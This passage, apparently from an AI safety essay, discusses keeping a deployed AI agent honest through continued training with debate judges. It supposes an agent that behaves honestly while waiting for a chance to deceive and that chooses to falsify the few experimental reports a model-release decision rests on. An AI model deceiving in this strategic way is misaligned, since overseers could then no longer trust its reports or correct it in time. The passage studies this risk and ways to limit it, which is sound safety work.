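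Continued training is meant to keep the agent honest after deployment, but it can do so only if the judges keep scoring debates accurately and the company can correct the agent before it does serious harm. A long record of honest work doesn't show that the agent will stay honest, since it may be waiting for a better opportunity to act dishonestly.

How much error the company can tolerate depends on where the errors fall. Suppose the agent reports 99% of 1,000 experiments honestly, so ten results are false. If these are scattered at random and the company draws on all 1,000, they may hardly matter. But if the decision to release a new model depends on just ten experiments, and the agent can choose when to lie, all ten could be false. The agent would be 99% honest in both cases, so the company would also have to limit how much depends on any small set of results.
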